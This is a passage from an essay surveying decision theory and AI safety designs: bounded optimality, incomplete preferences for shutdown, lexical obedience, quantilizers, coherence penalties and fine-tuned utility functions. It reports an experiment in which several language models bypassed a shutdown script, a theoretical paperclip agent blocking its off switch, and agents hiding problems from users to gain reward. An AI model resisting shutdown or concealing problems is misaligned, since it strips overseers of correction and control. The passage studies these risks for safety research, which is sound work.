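*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function also requires completeness: it can encode only goals whose outcomes are all comparable on one scale, which excludes preferential gaps. People's departures from the axioms are weaker evidence against the reward hypothesis because, as Bowling and colleagues note, a person's goal can be consistent even if she pursues it inconsistently.

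The hypothesis is therefore false as a claim about every goal anyone might have. It remains a good approximation for many tasks, and some of its defenders want to rely on it much more heavily. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human ratings limit what AI can achieve. A rater who reads a cake recipe can reward only what she already recognises as good, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. The paper proposes that agents learn from the consequences of their actions, including exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. Its best example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

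A proof checker provides an almost perfect reward, but most human goals have no comparable reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose measurable signals and combine them into a reward that suits the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture according to how satisfied she is. They expect people to correct bad rewards in this way before they do much harm, though they concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

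The proposal makes the reward easier to change, but at any moment the agent still maximises one number. People can correct the reward only if they notice the problem and the agent doesn't interfere. If hiding a problem from its user raises the agent's reward, the agent has a reason to hide it. A user may also be satisfied without becoming fitter.

### Small worlds and limited computers

Even a goal that fits all the axioms may be impossible to pursue by calculation. Savage illustrated the difficulty with two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, so the agent must list every state of the world and every act before it chooses. This is possible only in what he called a small world, and he thought nobody could plan a picnic or play chess this way.

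Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, concludes that expected utility theory confines AI to small worlds. He counted the chatbots and search engines of 2023 among these narrow systems, and suggested that worries about their alignment might become less urgent. Chatbots have since become too general for that classification. But they did not become general by listing the states of the world and assigning each a utility, so his point that expected utility calculations are limited to small worlds still holds.

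In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a way to keep utility as a standard without asking the agent to calculate it. Their idea, bounded optimality, applies the standard to programs instead of actions. For a machine M and a set of situations E, the boundedly optimal program is

the program p, among those M can run, with the highest V(p, M, E)

where V is the average utility that results from running p on M in those situations.

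A mail-sorting machine might have two seconds for each letter. A careful program reads 99% of addresses correctly but takes three seconds, and a quick one reads 90% correctly in one second. The quick program is better on this machine because the careful one always misses the deadline. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program needs only 1.5 seconds and becomes the better choice. The utility function is used only to compare the programs, and neither program has to contain one or consider whether to keep thinking.

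Finding the best program may be harder than any decision the program will make, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

### What today's general systems show

Training a neural network resembles a rough search of this kind. The strongest general systems of late 2026 are networks trained on text, human feedback and automatically graded tasks. Their developers did not write a utility function over states of the world into them. A machine can therefore be very general without an explicit utility function, which counts against the claim that designers must start by writing one down.

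Their success is weaker evidence on other questions. Training does maximise accuracy in predicting text, or a reward, although neither ranks states of the world. A network could also develop preferences that nobody wrote into it, as Mazeika and colleagues' results on larger models suggest. These systems also haven't been fairly compared with machines that have an explicit utility function over the whole world, since nobody knows how to write or maximise such a function.

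Buchanan and Foster interpret a language model's next-word scores as utilities, but they stress that the architecture does not guarantee that the axioms hold. How coherent to make a general system is therefore partly a design decision, and several proposals deliberately weaken one part of the rational-agent model.

### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

The best-developed of these proposals addresses the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that works competently but doesn't resist when people switch it off. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, 13 language models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, each was told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script 88% to 95% of the time.

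Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this tells us little about catastrophes. The task was harmless, and the models had been told to finish it. Simply asking the models to comply cut resistance to 2% in o3 and zero in GPT-5, though only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

The theoretical worry does not depend on such experiments. Elliott Thornley considered an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. He assumed that the agent plans ahead and cares about the button only for its consequences. Under these and a few standard conditions, he proved that the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is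 shut down. With complete preferences, it leaves the button alone only when it values the two prospects exactly equally, so a small improvement to either one would lead it to interfere.

Thornley instead proposes preferential gaps. His agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Suppose the agent makes paperclips and can use one paperclip's worth of wire to block the shutdown button.

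| | Paperclips if it stops after 1 hour | Paperclips if it stops after 2 hours | Chance of 2 hours | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 25 | 50% | 17.5 |
| Block the button | 9 | 24 | 90% | 22.5 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. Whether it runs for one hour or two, it would make one fewer paperclip by blocking the button, so it leaves the button alone. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not change its chance of being shut down at any moment. The argument works only if the agent loses something by resisting shutdown, since these preferences would not otherwise rule out blocking the button.

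To train such an agent, Thornley gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. Suppose a good run of either length earns 1 the first time and 0.5 if it repeats the previous length. Over two runs, an agent that always picks the long run earns 1.5. An agent that picks at random earns 1 on the first run and an average of 0.75 on the second. Its total of 1.75 is the most an agent can get without a memory, so the agent being trained learns to choose the length at random while still doing each run well. Thornley and colleagues reported in 2025 that this worked well for simple reinforcement learning agents. Thorstad writes that Cullen and colleagues reported in 2026 near-optimal usefulness and neutrality in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares.

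A gridworld offers few ways to resist shutdown, so these results show that the training method can work, but not that a general assistant trained this way would be safe. Thorstad also objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make the agent perform worse. The table suggests one way this could happen, because nothing in it depends on why the agent stops. If a flood rather than a button would end the run, the same agent would refuse to spend even one paperclip on a flood barrier. A company that wants its robots to look after themselves would have to give them some other reason to do so.

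### Putting one instruction above everything else

Thorstad describes telling his dog to drop something it would like to eat. The dog lets go when asked. He thinks the natural explanation is that the dog's preference depends on whether he has asked. A machine might likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop once someone tells it to.

Benavoli and colleagues build a similar condition into the utility function. They first consider an agent that adds a fixed value for shutting down to the value of its task. If shutting down is worth 100 and finishing the task is worth 150, the agent ignores an instruction to shut down. If the task is worth 50, it shuts down even when nobody has asked. No fixed value avoids both errors for every task. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make the value of shutting down depend on what the person has said. They also give obedience lexical priority,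 so the agent considers the task only when its options are equally obedient.

We can write each option as a pair of numbers, with obedience first and the task second. The pair (1, 0) then beats (0, 1,000,000), just as a word beginning with A comes before any word beginning with B in a dictionary. This design gives up continuity, because no gain on the task compensates for even a small chance of disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues prove that it meets the requirements of the shutdown problem, but they acknowledge that such priorities would be hard for a machine to learn from preference data.

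Strict priority can also keep an agent from pursuing its lower-ranked goals. If its top priority is to maximize the probability that it will obey commands, it may spend all its time checking its microphone in case it misses one, because even a tiny increase in that probability outranks the whole task. Designers could reduce the problem by giving priority only to the agent's response to commands it has already received. But the agent would have no reason to keep its microphone working unless they added another rule.

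Benavoli and colleagues suggest the same treatment for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model, so that these instructions always outrank a user's requests. Current models do not follow such a strict order. Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

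### Stopping short of the maximum

Other designs keep the utility function but limit how hard the agent pursues it. The simplest is a satisficer, based on Herbert Simon's idea of accepting an option that is good enough. If a factory needs 1,000 paperclips, a satisficer might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of making them. By contrast, a maximiser whose utility is capped at 1,000 paperclips would still use resources to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, perhaps by building a second factory or recounting the paperclips for ever.

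A satisficer gives up the guarantee of finding the best option but offers less protection in return than it seems to. It accepts any plan above the threshold, even one that is disastrous or that creates an unrestricted maximiser to do the job. Its safety depends on which plans it considers first, and the rule does not specify the order.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, from 2016, does specify where the plans come from. The designer begins with a source of ordinary plans, such as a model of what a competent person might do. The quantilizer ranks these plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q at 1%, it picks from the best hundredth. Taylor proved that, for any measure of harm that is never negative,

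expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a plan drawn from the source

If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, a 1% quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a catastrophic one, even if every catastrophic plan has a very high utility. A maximiser choosing from the same plans might pick a catastrophic one every time.

The main appeal of this guarantee is that the designer does not need to know what harm would look like. But it requires ordinary plans to be safe enough to begin with, and it weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, the limit rises to 10¹⁰ times the original harm, which is no protection. The quantilizer also gives up most of the benefit of superhuman planning, because the source will hardly ever contain a brilliant plan that no competent person would think of.

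### Services instead of a single agent

K. Eric Drexler questioned whether general AI needs to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design a circuit and a third test the design. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do almost anything. An individual service might well maximise a utility function, such as the speed of a circuit, but no utility function would cover the whole collection's effects on the world.

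A company that wanted a new drug could use one service to suggest molecules, another to predict side effects and a third to plan trials, with people choosing between the results. None of the services would have a reason to acquire money or stay switched on after its task was done. The company would work more slowly than with a single agent, might miss plans that depend on seeing the whole problem at once, and would need people to coordinate the services. If those people handed the coordination to another service with a long-term goal, the collection could start to behave like the single agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

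Silver and Sutton recommend almost the opposite. They want an agent to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, adapting to its user and accepting short-term losses to reach long-term goals. They acknowledge that this gives people fewer opportunities to intervene. Tarsney's argument from demand applies here too, because customers will pay for a system that carries out a whole project. Drexler's proposal shows that general ability does not logically require a unified agent, but it gives little reason to expect developers to stop building unified agents.

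### Penalties for incoherence

Some economists want to make AI systems more coherent, for good practical reasons. A model whose forecasts contradict each other is hard to rely on, and a trader can exploit it. Andrews proposes measuring such contradictions and penalising them during training, which doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers. Because a representation theorem works in both directions, a model that passes the full test behaves, on the questions asked, exactly as some consistent agent would.

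For probabilities, the penalty is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked from the best Dutch book against the model. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it stays dry. The bettor places 50 cents' worth of bets against each.

| | Bet against rain | Bet against dry | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | −$0.15 | +$0.25 | $0.10 |
| It stays dry | +$0.35 | −$0.25 | $0.10 |

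The bettor makes 10 cents whatever the weather, and no other way of dividing the dollar guarantees more, so the penalty is 0.10. If the model lowers the two figures to 60% and 40%, the penalty falls to zero.

For choices from budgets, Andrews sets the penalty as the gap between the efficiency index and 1. A further penalty covers choices among investments whose payoffs depend on circumstances, and it tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain all the choices. A computer can calculate each penalty quickly and generate an unlimited number of questions. Andrews suggests that a second model could search for questions likely to expose contradictions, and that developers should word each question in several ways. A model would then be penalized if its answer changed with the wording, which would address the weakness that choice tests on language models have exposed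 most clearly.

Andrews has not yet trained a model this way, but related work is encouraging. He cites a study by Paleka and colleagues where models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast real events, and its forecasts became more consistent even though they hadn't trained it for consistency. These results show that accuracy and consistency often go together, but not that penalizing inconsistency would make a model more accurate.

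In the weather example, a model that gives a 100% chance of rain and a 0% chance of a dry day, every day, has a penalty of zero, however often the weather is dry. Andrews accepts that a fully coherent model could have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, and he recommends the penalties only as an addition to other kinds of training. He also points out that the choice of axioms matters. The strictest test would penalize a model for avoiding unknown odds, even though doing so may be sensible caution.

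A penalty could also remove a safety feature. Thornley's agent is designed to choose at random between short and long runs, and its lack of preference between them keeps it from resisting shutdown. If developers trained it to make the same choice every time, they would give it a preference.

### Giving a model a chosen utility function

Coherence doesn't determine an agent's goal, so a developer could try to supply the goal as well. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They picked two utility functions from economics, worked out the best strategy under each in simple games about cooperation, trust and bargaining, and fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples that included both the reasoning and the answers.

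One version of the model, *homo economicus*, cares only about its own payoff. The other, *homo moralis*, also asks what would happen if everybody acted as it does. In the standard formula, by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, its utility is

(1 − κ) × (own payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player did the same)

where κ measures the strength of the moral concern. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and that someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Against a cooperator, a player with κ = 0.6 values cheating at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 and cooperating at 3, so it cooperates. A selfish player compares 5 with 3 and cheats.

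Lu and colleagues then tested the models on problems that were not in the training data. In one problem, two companies repeatedly set prices, and the prompt encouraged either collusion or competition.

| Model | Prices when the prompt encouraged collusion | Prices when the prompt stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Highest, close to a monopoly's | Slightly above the competitive level |
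| *Homo economicus* | Moderately above the competitive level | At the competitive level |
| *Homo moralis* | Lowest of the three, but still above the competitive level | Well below the competitive level |

Training on a few games thus changed behaviour in a market and answers about self-driving cars. Both fine-tuned models approved of cars that save the most lives, but *homo economicus* was less willing to buy one when its own family would be at risk, while *homo moralis* gave the same answer whoever was in the car. Buchanan and Foster targeted only risk aversion. They fine-tuned an open model to several levels of it, and the model's choices between portfolios closely matched those levels.

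The wording of the prompt still affected both fine-tuned models' prices, though less than it affected GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning gave the models a strong tendency to act on the chosen utility function, but a developer who relied on that function alone would have mispredicted the prices under at least one prompt.

Developers want a model to be consistent and to have a well-chosen utility function, and the experiment also separates the two. Both fine-tuned models were more self-consistent than GPT-4o in the games, which made them easier to predict. Whether customers paid more or less depended on the utility function that Lu and colleagues had chosen, not on consistency, so a consistent model with a badly chosen function would reliably overcharge customers.

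Developers do not have to make a system equally coherent in every respect. Lacking a preference about being switched off might make a system much safer, while holding contradictory beliefs about the weather has no obvious safety benefit. A penalty for contradictory probabilities applies only to a system's beliefs, so developers could use it on Thornley's agent without filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. A quantilizer also benefits from accurate and consistent forecasts, since it has to rank plans before it picks one.
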